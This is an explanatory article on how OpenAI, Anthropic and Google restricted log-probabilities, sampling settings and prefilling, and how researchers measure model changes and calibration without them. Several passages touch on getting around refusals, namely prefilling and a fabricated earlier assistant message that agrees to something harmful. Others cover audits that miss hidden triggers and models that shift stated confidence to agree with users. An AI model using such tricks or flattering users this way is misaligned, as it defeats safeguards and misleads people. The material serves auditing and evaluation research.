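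The researchers found no changes in 19 OpenAI endpoints, which they observed for a combined 6.9 years. This is good evidence that OpenAI was not making large changes often. If each endpoint had changed once a year, finding no changes in that time would have been extremely unlikely. The researchers could have missed smaller changes because they set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. They found two suspected changes among four endpoints on Microsoft's Azure, at least one of them in GPT-4o, so models sold under the same name may behave differently depending on the seller.

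This method replaces only part of what Finlayson and colleagues had proposed. It shows that the outputs have shifted but can't distinguish a new hidden prompt from retraining or different hardware. It also depends on companies continuing to provide log-probabilities. When the researchers checked OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, only 23% of the working endpoints provided them. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter, but not on its own API, which makes each test through OpenRouter more expensive. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a reply says that Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intentional.

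Other researchers have tried to work without the token probabilities that APIs return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) detects changes using only the text of the replies, and tests this on live APIs and on models altered by fine-tuning and pruning. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which tests whether a model comes from a known training run, estimates token probabilities from up to 16 samples per passage. These estimates are very rough, but the test only needs to rank the probabilities correctly, and it compensates by using many passages. The experiment used three million passages, which required up to 48 million samples.

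### What 20 log-probabilities reveal about number formats

The remaining log-probabilities also reveal the numerical format of a model's logits, which companies rarely publish. The FP32 format uses 32 bits per number. BF16 uses 16, which saves memory and time but allows only 65,536 possible values. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a paper by Zhang, Rando and colleagues for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, showed how to identify the format from a single API call.

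The method works because every log-probability is a logit minus the same constant. The three cities have log-probabilities of -0.35, -1.35 and -3.35. Adding 3.35 to each gives 3, 2 and 0, so the logits could have come from a format that stores only whole numbers. If "Sydney" had a logit of 2.3, no constant would turn all three into whole numbers. BF16 values are much more closely spaced, but the test is the same. The researchers try every constant that would make the first log-probability a valid BF16 value, and check whether any of them also makes the other 19 valid. If none does, they rule out BF16 and try the next format.

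Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used FP32 logits, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, and Gemini 2.0 used FP32. Outsiders can't confirm this, and a model may use other formats in its other layers. Knowing the format is of little use to someone trying to steal a model, but it could help a customer notice that a provider had quietly switched to one that costs less to run. The method needs no logit bias, so the March 2024 changes did not affect it. A provider could block it by adding a little random noise to each log-probability.

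### Should a public API serve auditors?

Both the monitoring and the format test use what *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* calls grey-box access. In that paper, Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who sees only text can't examine an AI system properly. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and can easily miss a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. They also can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter in front of it. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

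Token probabilities would give auditors only a small part of the access that Casper and colleagues argue for. They give one example of a test that needs the probabilities, in which the tester keeps changing a prompt in whatever way makes a harmful reply more likely. With the probabilities, the tester can see progress long before the model gives that reply. But Casper and colleagues argue mostly for access to weights and internal states, fine-tuning, and documents about how the company trained the model. Of these, an auditor would get only limited fine-tuning even if the 2023 API were fully restored.

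The strongest objection to offering such access through a commercial API is that anyone with a credit card can use the API, and the company can't tell an auditor's queries from a thief's. Casper and colleagues themselves suggest that a company could instead let auditors run any analysis on a model through a special interface that never releases the weights, or have them work in a secure room on its premises. Contracts and legal penalties could discourage leaks, as they do for auditors in other industries.

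This argument is convincing for weights and internal states, where one leak could give away the whole model, but less so for a short list of log-probabilities. Auditors need the company's agreement to get special access, and the company can refuse or attach conditions. Chauvin and colleagues could check ten providers because they needed no one's permission. The providers they contacted either declined to give details or didn't answer.

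## Log-probabilities and sampling settings on reasoning models

The log-probabilities that OpenAI still offered after March 2024 came from chat models such as GPT-4o. Its reasoning models usually return none, and callers usually can't change their sampling settings either. Anthropic appears never to have offered log-probabilities, but it let callers change sampling settings until it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026.

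Callers made these adjustments mainly with temperature, top_p and top_k. Top_p and top_k exclude unlikely tokens. With top_p at 0.95, the software keeps tokens in order from the most likely until their probabilities total at least 0.95, then picks only from those. In the three-city example, it would keep "Canberra" and "Sydney", whose probabilities total 0.964, and exclude "Melbourne". Setting top_k to 2 would keep the two most likely tokens, which gives the same result here.

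### OpenAI's models

OpenAI's early reasoning models, from o1 in 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, did not return log-probabilities. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quoted the error message for the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Another developer tested which settings each model from o1 to GPT-5.2 accepted, and reported in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* that reasoning models generally allow no sampling parameters, which would rule out temperature and logit bias.

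This changed with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI lets callers choose a reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-5.1 added the value "none". Developers found that GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities at this setting, although OpenAI had not announced it. GPT-5.2 used "none" by default and accepted temperature and top_p at that setting.

One developer was not sure these settings did anything. Earlier reasoning models had a fixed top_p of 0.98 and returned an error for any other value, so OpenAI might have removed the error without making the setting work. A researcher can check by asking for a random word a hundred times at temperature 0 and a hundred times at temperature 1. If the replies vary equally in both sets, the temperature setting has no effect.

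In 2026 several developers reported that requests for log-probabilities were failing. One said these requests had worked on GPT-5.2 until a few days earlier. Another found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of each generated token, but that requests for two or more alternatives at each position failed. Requests for up to five alternatives worked on GPT-5.1.

These were probably faults, because the API returned a general server error, whereas OpenAI has specific messages for requests it doesn't allow. A developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 while GPT-5.4 mini still failed, which looks more like an incomplete repair than a new policy. But a researcher in the middle of a study could not have known that at the time, or been sure that the function would come back.

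OpenAI has since documented the rule in *Using GPT-6*, which, as of 22 October 2026, required callers to remove temperature, top_p and both log-probability settings unless reasoning effort was "none". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna support "none". Callers can't get log-probabilities from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, or from GPT-6.1 Sol, the successor to GPT-6 Sol, because neither supports it.

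### What remains after GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions on 14 January 2027. It announced this on 14 October 2026, giving three months' notice instead of the six it normally promises. Its policy allows shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it, but OpenAI cited neither reason in the announcement. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models.

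After that date, OpenAI will provide log-probabilities mainly from reasoning models with reasoning turned off. It will shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027. As of 18 November 2026, it had not scheduled a shutdown for GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna.

These models are a reasonable replacement for researchers who want log-probabilities from any recent model, for example to classify headlines. They are less useful for studying how OpenAI's models behave in practice, because GPT-6 Luna may answer differently with and without reasoning, and either version may differ from Astra. Earlier results from GPT-4o, including Betley and colleagues' emergent misalignment experiment and part of Zhang and colleagues' work on number formats, are also about to become impossible to repeat. OpenAI may in some cases sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but developers must arrange this with its sales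 team.

### Anthropic's models

Anthropic never offered logit bias, and there is no sign that it offered log-probabilities. Its guide to moving to Claude Opus 5, which covers upgrades from models as old as Claude Sonnet 3.7, explains what to do about temperature, top_p and top_k but mentions no log-probability setting. Anthropic's *Release notes* don't announce one between mid-March and November 2026 either.

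Anthropic had already limited the sampling settings on some models in 2025. It warned customers that Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, accepted temperature or top_p but not both in one request. Opus 4.7 followed on 16 April 2026 and rejected any non-default value of temperature, top_p or top_k, as do Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. In August Anthropic removed the three settings from its Python SDK, so a program that uses them through the SDK fails before it sends a request.

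Anthropic's launch post for Opus 4.7 listed two changes that customers should plan for, both affecting token usage. It did not mention the change to the sampling settings, so anyone who read only the post would have learned of it from an error.

In November 2026, Anthropic still sold some older models that let users change the temperature, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It had scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November. Researchers can ask for continued access to some retired models, including Opus 4.1, through Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program.

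### The end of prefilling

Anthropic also used to allow prefilling, in which the caller writes the start of the model's reply. If the caller supplied "The answer is (", the model would continue from there, most likely with the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Prefilling partly replaced logit bias, because it stopped the model from opening with a polite sentence.

Prefilling was also the closest a Claude user could get to the old completion interface. A researcher could put "The keys to the cabinet" at the start of the reply and see how the model continued, without making the words look like a user's question. However, the model was still trained as an assistant, and the researcher still couldn't see probabilities. Safety testers could write the opening words of a harmful answer and check whether the model carried on or stopped. Anyone trying to get past a refusal could do the same, which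 gives a company an obvious reason to end prefilling, though Anthropic gives no reason in its migration guide.

Prefilling ended with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The API began returning an error for prefilled requests, according to Laravel News' *Claude Opus 4.6 adds adaptive thinking, 128K output, compaction API, and more*. Sonnet 4.6 rejected them too, according to an error message that a user posted in *Bug*, a report on Google's developer forum. The message said that a conversation must end with a user's message.

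Anthropic recommends structured outputs, which make a reply follow a format that the caller specifies, or instructions in the system prompt. These are good replacements when the caller only wants a tidy answer, but they don't let a tester start the model in the middle of a sentence. The tester can still write an earlier assistant message in which the model seems to have agreed to something harmful, and then ask it to continue. That tests how the model responds to a new request, and the result may differ from what it would have done if it had been finishing the sentence.

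Callers have since lost another way to control the start of a reply, which was to force the model to call a tool (send a structured request to an outside program) and read the answer from that request. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the end of forced tool calls on those two models, and Anthropic has also ended them on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

Callers can't turn reasoning off on Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*, every response can begin with reasoning, and the API omits the reasoning text by default. GPT-6 Astra has no setting without reasoning either, so researchers can't compare these models' answers with and without reasoning.

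### The rules in late 2026

The table gives the rules in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation as of the date in the last column. "Not mentioned" means that OpenAI's guide to the GPT-6 models doesn't cover the setting. The entries for Opus 5.5 are based on Anthropic's list of differences between that model and Opus 5, which doesn't mention restoring anything that Opus 5 lacked.

| Provider and model | Log-probabilities | Logit bias | Temperature | Prefilling | Date |
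|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | not mentioned | default only | not mentioned | 22 October 2026 |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only at effort "none" | not mentioned | adjustable only at effort "none" | not mentioned | 22 October 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 | no | no | default only | no | 28 November 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 | no | no | default only | no | 3 September 2026 |
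| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 | no | no | default only | no | 31 August 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude Haiku 5.5 | no | no | other values can cause an error | can cause an error | 10 November 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5 | no | no | adjustable | yes | 10 November 2026 |

Google has also withdrawn log-probabilities from its newer models. A forum reply described their absence from Gemini 3 models as intentional but gave no reason.

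### Log-probabilities after hidden reasoning

Even if OpenAI returned log-probabilities for Astra's answers, they would be harder to interpret than those of GPT-4o. Miller's advice to sample repeatedly when a model reasons first follows from a simple formula. If x is the question, r a reasoning trace and a the answer, the probability that the model gives this answer is

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

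where the sum covers every trace the model might write. An API could report only P(a | x, r), the answer's probability after the one trace that the model did write.

Suppose 80% of a model's reasoning traces favour "yes" and the rest favour "no". When the model answers, the probability of "yes" is 0.999 after the first kind of trace and 0.001 after the second. The model answers "yes" about 80% of the time, but a single call would show only one of those two probabilities. The caller couldn't see the trace, so they wouldn't know that another call might give the opposite figure.

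A researcher could solve this by making many calls and either averaging the reported probabilities or counting the answers. In this example, both methods have a standard error of about four percentage points with 100 calls, so a researcher loses very little when the API withholds the log-probabilities.

Losing log-probabilities matters more when a rare reply is possible after most traces, because a few calls with log-probabilities could reveal it. Chauvin and colleagues' cheap test for unannounced changes would also be less reliable on a reasoning model, because the first token's log-probabilities would vary with the hidden trace from call to call.

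### Why the companies restrict these settings

OpenAI and Anthropic have said very little about why they restrict these settings. OpenAI's error message and its GPT-6 guide state the rule without giving a reason. Anthropic recommends prompting to guide the model's behaviour, and notes that a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs". That makes the loss of the temperature setting matter less, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic removed it.

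The rule on temperature may be meant to protect quality. A reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens, and one bad token can send the rest off course. If each token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so, a trace of 10,000 tokens stays on course about 90% of the time. If a higher temperature raised that chance to 1 in 1,000, almost no trace of that length would stay on course. This explanation fits OpenAI's rule well, because the rule allows the settings when the model doesn't reason. Concern about competitors copying the model fits less well, since a competitor could still collect log-probabilities from GPT-6 Sol at effort "none".

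The same explanation doesn't work for Anthropic, because Opus 5 rejects a changed temperature even when reasoning is off. Model stealing is also an unlikely motive. Carlini and colleagues suspected that temperature might leak logits, but their attacks relied on logit bias, which Anthropic didn't offer.

A better guess is that Anthropic fixed Opus 4.7's sampling settings to protect its text watermark, a hidden pattern that lets someone with a secret key recognise Claude's writing. Anthropic says the software picks each word using the key and the last few words in place of the usual random number generator. At temperature 0 the software makes no random choice, so the key has no effect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from older models may not reliably carry the watermark when the caller changes temperature, top_p or top_k. But Anthropic didn't list Opus 4.7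 among the watermarked models until November 2026, more than six months after fixing its settings, and has not named the watermark as the reason.

### What fixed settings do to experiments

Researchers often set the temperature to 0 to get the same answers on every run. Anthropic is right that this was never guaranteed, but small numerical differences could change a token only where the top two candidates were almost equally likely. At the default temperature, any token can change between runs.

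If a model answers each of 500 questions correctly 70% of the time, the difference between two runs of the test has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. A replication could therefore easily miss the published score by three points even if nobody made a mistake. Running the test four times in both the original study and the replication halves that error and quadruples the cost. Miller had already recommended repeated runs over a temperature of 0, so a careful study loses little except money. Repeating an older study on a newer model is harder because, if the original used a temperature of 0, a different result could come from the model or from the temperature.

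Studies that vary the temperature are no longer possible on these models. In the three-city example, "Melbourne" has a probability of 0.002 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.035 at 1 and 0.122 at 2. A tester looking for rare harmful replies could therefore raise the temperature to find some with fewer calls, but the results would not show how often such replies occur in ordinary use. If every customer has to use the default, a test at the default matches what customers get.

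OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* says that OpenRouter ignores the three sampling settings on Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error. A researcher who compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 through OpenRouter would find no effect and might mistakenly publish that as a fact about the model.

The watermark could also interfere with repeated sampling, the main substitute for log-probabilities. Counting replies works only if each call is a fresh random draw. If the key and the last few words fully determine the next word, two calls that have produced the same text so far will continue with the same word, and a hundred calls could contain far less information than a hundred independent ones. A researcher can check for this by sending one prompt many times, then repeating the test with small changes in wording. If the replies vary much more across the reworded prompts than across the identical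 ones, counting replies may give the wrong probabilities.

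## Calibration research without token probabilities

Researchers who study calibration used to take a model's confidence directly from its token probabilities. When a commercial model returns only text, they have to prompt it to state its confidence, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Both methods give usable numbers, but these can differ from the token probabilities.

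### Expected calibration error

A model is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

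ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total, so a bin with more answers counts for more.

Suppose a model answers 50 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 40 right, and answers another 50 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 33 right. Its accuracies are 0.80 and 0.66, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.06, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.08.

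*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that the choice of bins affects the result. If all 100 answers went into one bin, the average confidence would be 0.75 and the accuracy 0.73. The ECE would be only 0.02, because the model's overconfidence on one half of the answers would cancel its underconfidence on the other.

A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that the confidence scores are useful. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a system is perfectly calibrated if it gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Xiong, Hu and colleagues found a similar case in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023). When GPT-4 reasoned step by step on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it gave every answer 100% confidence and was right 93.6% of the time. Its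 ECE was low, at 0.064, but its confidence scores couldn't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers therefore also report an AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the 100-question example, the AUC is 0.59, counting ties as half, so the model's confidence is only slightly better than chance at identifying its mistakes.

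### What token probabilities showed

The first results were poor. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the probabilities of three early models, T5, BART and GPT-2, matched their accuracy on questions, and found that the answer was "a relatively emphatic no".

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had much better results with larger models. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported good calibration on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer and then evaluate whether it was true. They used the probability of "True", which they called P(True), as the measure of confidence. They also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question, without reference to a particular answer. These predictions generalized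 partly to new kinds of tasks, but were less well calibrated there.

Stanford's HELM, a large collection of tests described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), measures calibration on classification tasks. HELM treats the highest probability the model gives any possible answer as the model's confidence, and uses it to calculate the ECE. It also measures selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on only the questions where this probability is high. If a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, it should do better on these questions than on the whole set. Neither measure can be calculated this way for a model that returns only text.

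The best-known calibration result is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which plots accuracy against confidence on part of the MMLU exam benchmark before and after post-training. Confidence was the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A to D. OpenAI called the base model "highly calibrated" and said post-training had hurt its calibration significantly. Once OpenAI added log-probabilities to its chat models, outsiders could have made the plot for the post-trained model, but they couldn't have made the one for the base model because OpenAI never sold access to it.

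*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* reports a more favourable result for GPT-4. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time on answers with a similar probability. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, since GPT-4 could have lost some calibration in post-training and still be much better calibrated than GPT-3.5.

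An example shows why post-training might have this effect. Suppose that on some kind of question, the base model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the first is right 70% of the time and the second 30%. The model is perfectly calibrated, and if it samples its answers, it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Training that rewards right answers will push it towards always giving the first answer, which raises its accuracy to 70% but its confidence to nearly 100%.

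Experiments on open models fit this explanation. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured calibration over the meanings of answers instead of their exact words, and found that even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were remarkably well calibrated. It also compared the base model Mistral 7B with two models derived from it. The one trained to imitate example dialogues was still fairly well calibrated, but the one also trained on pairs of better and worse answers was much less so. Imitation, like pretraining but unlike preference training, penalises a model for probabilities that don't match how often each continuation occurs.

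### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest substitute for token probabilities is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had models give a best guess and the probability that it was correct, from 0.0 to 1.0, in a single reply. In other versions, the model gave two or four guesses with a probability for each, stated its confidence in a second message, or chose a phrase such as "Almost certain". The researchers converted these phrases to numbers using a survey of 123 people.

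The researchers wanted to compare these statements with the models' own probabilities, but most of the models were closed and returned none. They therefore asked each question ten times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer. The table shows the results on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, with the four-guess prompt for stated confidence. The last two columns give selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on the model's most confident answers, averaged over different shares of answers kept.

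| Model | ECE, share of ten replies | ECE, stated confidence | Selective accuracy, share of ten replies | Selective accuracy, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 |

Stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error for all five models, often by a wide margin, and the stated numbers were about right on average. But for four of the five models, stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

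The comparison also makes the probabilities look slightly worse calibrated than they are, because they are estimated from only ten replies. If a perfectly calibrated model always gives the likelier of two answers a probability of 0.7, that answer will sometimes appear nine times in ten replies and sometimes six, and this noise alone produces an ECE of about 0.07. Noise can't account for most of the difference, because using 20 replies instead of ten did not meaningfully improve the result for GPT-3.5. The Claude models were at a further disadvantage because Tian and colleagues kept their default top_p of 0.7. In the three-city example, "Canberra" has a probability of 0.705, so this setting would exclude the other answers, and all ten replies would be "Canberra".

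The calibration of a model's stated confidence depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. On SciQ, GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.201 when it was prompted for one guess and 0.056 when it was prompted for four. Tian and colleagues suggest that considering alternatives reduces overconfidence in models as it does in people. Researchers who report GPT-4's stated confidence therefore need to specify the prompt they used.

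Xiong and colleagues tested five models on arithmetic, law, ethics and other subjects, and found the models' stated confidence much less trustworthy on harder tasks. Most of the values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and the researchers thought the models might be imitating how people talk about confidence. When simply asked for its confidence, GPT-4 had an average ECE of 0.18 and an average AUC of 0.63, while GPT-3's AUC was 0.51, barely better than guessing.

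### Comparing repeated answers

Xiong and colleagues also measured how often a model agrees with itself. The researcher takes the model's original answer, asks the question M more times, and counts the replies that match:

confidence = (number of matching replies) / M

If the original answer is 42 and four of five further replies are also 42, the confidence is 0.8.

For GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning, five replies raised the AUC on GSM8K from 0.55 for stated confidence to 0.93. The model is unlikely to repeat the same arithmetic slip in every reply, so wrong answers tend to differ. On professional law questions, the AUC rose only from 0.52 to 0.66. Across all five datasets, the average AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.73 and the average ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.19. The cost grows in proportion to the number of replies, and the benefit levels off as researchers add more.

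This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, whose baseline also measured agreement, across ten replies, and had a worse ECE than stated confidence. Part of the explanation is that they tested factual recall without reasoning. A model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it, so its replies will agree but be wrong. On TruthfulQA, which consists of questions about such misconceptions, the ECE for agreement across ten GPT-4 replies was 0.445.

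The two papers also agree more than they seem to. Xiong and colleagues tested a prompt that asked for several guesses in a single call. Its average ECE was 0.18, about as good as that of five reasoned replies, but its AUC was only 0.65. The prompt also didn't let GPT-3.5 reason before answering, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K was 23%, compared with 80% when it worked step by step.

### Semantic entropy

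Counting matches is easy when the answer is a number or a letter. For a whole sentence, two replies can differ in every word and mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping the replies by meaning. Their aim was to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that the model might well have given another. The method has three steps:

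1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. Another language model, in their case GPT-3.5, judges this.
3. Estimate the probability of each group and calculate the entropy, which is low when nearly all the probability is in one group and high when it is spread out.

The formula is

SE = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of group c. In the original version, P(c) comes from the token probabilities of the answers in the group, adjusted for their length. In the "discrete" version, which needs only text, it is the group's share of the ten answers.

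For example, if seven of ten answers give Canberra as the capital of Australia, in various wordings, and three give Sydney, the discrete semantic entropy is −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if each had a different meaning. Without grouping by meaning, ten differently worded answers of Canberra would also score 2.30.

The grouping isn't perfect. Asked when a television service launched, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups, because the year doesn't imply the day, and wrongly flagged the answer as uncertain.

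Farquhar and colleagues used the discrete version on GPT-4 because OpenAI's API gave no probabilities for it at the time. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split the text into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. High entropy among these answers and the original claim predicted that the claim was false better than asking GPT-4 whether it was likely to be true.

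The methods differ greatly in cost. The table's figures for grouping ten answers assume that the program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions.

| Method | Calls per question | Needs log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 1 | yes |
| Stated confidence in the same reply | 1 | no |
| Stated confidence in a second message | 2 | no |
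| Agreement among replies | about 5 to 10 | no |
| Semantic entropy | 10, plus 18 to 90 short comparisons | only in the original version |

The comparisons can run on a cheaper model. They add little when the answers agree, and most when every answer is different.

### Comparisons where both kinds of measurement are possible

OpenAI's GPT-3 returned token probabilities, so Xiong and colleagues could compare them with the model's stated confidence on the same answers. They used only the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer, such as "35", and ignored the explanation. When the prompt asked for several guesses, the average AUC over five datasets was 0.62 for token probabilities and 0.54 for stated confidence. With step-by-step reasoning, the averages were 0.55 and 0.50. Token probabilities did better overall, but neither method was good, and stated confidence did better on a set of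 date problems with reasoning.

They also tried the probability of the entire reply. With step-by-step reasoning, this probability was so close to zero that its ECE almost equaled the model's accuracy on four of the five datasets. For example, if a model is right 52% of the time and its confidence is always about 0, its ECE is about 52 points. Describing token probabilities as well or badly calibrated therefore means little without specifying which tokens were used.

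Published comparisons of stated confidence with a model's probabilities often leave unclear how the probabilities were obtained. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews how earlier papers defined their scores. One used the average log-probability of all the tokens in a reasoning chain, while Tian and colleagues' "label probability" came from ten samples. Papers that reach different conclusions about whether stated confidence beats the model's probabilities may therefore have measured different things under the same name.

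Farquhar and colleagues calculated semantic entropy with and without token probabilities on open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The version with token probabilities had an average AUC of 0.79, and the discrete version, which doesn't use them, performed similarly. Both did much better than two methods that use token probabilities but don't group answers by meaning, the ordinary entropy of the sampled answers (0.69) and P(True) (0.70). So for spotting arbitrary errors, comparing the meanings of several answers mattered more than seeing the probabilities. The answers tested were about a sentence long and were written by models from 2023 or earlier.

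Token probabilities have a clearer advantage when a researcher can make only one call. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that stated nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers were right. The entropy of the logits from a single run separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence did.

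### Confidence after reasoning

Reasoning complicates all of these measurements. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* predicts that a model will be calibrated only if it already "knows" how likely each possible answer is when it starts to write. A model that has to work out the answer doesn't meet this condition, and the paper lists step-by-step reasoning among the things that can break calibration.

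The probability of a reasoning model's final answer is usually largely fixed during the trace, long before the model writes the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked this in open-weight models by measuring confidence in the final answer after each step of the reasoning. In most traces, the model went from having no clear guess to its final answer within a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b, this happened 43% to 68% of the way through the trace, depending on the dataset, and for a Gemma 4 model, 13% to 23%. The paper's scale runs from the model's confidence without reasoning to its confidence after the full trace, so a value of 1 doesn't mean a probability of 1.

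*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a stronger effect in models that answer questions about images. These models partly copied their answers from what they had just written. When the researchers asked a model to reason and answer again, with its earlier reasoning and answer still in the conversation, the answer's log-probability rose almost to zero, or near-certainty. In ordinary single answers, the more often the reasoning mentioned the predicted answer, the higher that answer's final probability tended to be, even when it was wrong.

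Text models may show a milder version of this. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a score based on token log-probabilities was 3% to 20% higher in the answer than in the reasoning before it. The difference is consistent but far from a collapse into certainty. However, because the score is averaged over many tokens, it could hide a larger difference at the few tokens that state the result.

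Some recent work avoids token probabilities. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should train models to be consistent with themselves, asks a model, before it answers a question, to estimate how likely it is to get it right. The researcher then compares that estimate with the model's accuracy over repeated attempts at the same question. This method suits reasoning models well, because each attempt produces a new reasoning trace and accuracy is measured across all of them.

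*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model state its confidence after reasoning, in one of three formats: a decimal with two digits, a whole number from 0 to 9, or "low", "medium" or "high". It also describes a training method called ReDoubt, which first trains a model for accuracy and then trains its stated confidence with a version of the logarithmic score. Under this score, a stated confidence of 0.7 scores ln 0.7 if the answer is right and ln 0.3 if it is wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 gives an average score of -0.61, while stating 0.99 gives -1.39. In the long run, the model scores best by stating its true accuracy.

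### How much the loss matters

Losing token probabilities mostly makes it more expensive to decide whether to trust an answer. Text-only semantic entropy did as well as the version with probabilities, but ten calls cost ten times as much as one. On a reasoning model, that comparison overstates the extra cost, because a researcher would have to repeat the question anyway to cover different traces. Token probabilities also would not catch the errors that checking for agreement between answers misses, because a model that always repeats the same misconception gives it a high probability.

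Repeated answers are worse than log-probabilities at distinguishing between high probabilities. If a model has a 97% chance of giving a particular answer, ten replies will all agree about 74% of the time, and the question will then look the same as one where the chance is 99.9%. For a hospital, the difference between one error in 33 answers and one in 1,000 matters. If the model is calibrated and answers without reasoning, a log-probability shows that difference in one call.

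Researchers can collect stated confidence from any model at little expense, but a model learns how to state it. ReDoubt trains stated confidence separately from accuracy, so a company could change the numbers a model states while leaving its answers nearly the same. Training can also distort those numbers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on human feedback adjust their confidence to agree with the user. An outsider who compares the stated confidence of two commercial models may therefore learn more about how their developers trained them to express certainty than about what either model knows.

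Studies of the internals of open models give mixed evidence on the value of stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports Miao and Ungar's finding that a model's internal signals for how likely it is to be right and for the confidence it states lie in perpendicular directions, so one can change without the other. The paper also describes a study in which the internal states behind a stated confidence contained information about it that the token log-probabilities did not. If this second result holds generally, stated confidence is more than a poor copy of the token probabilities, and researchers would want both.

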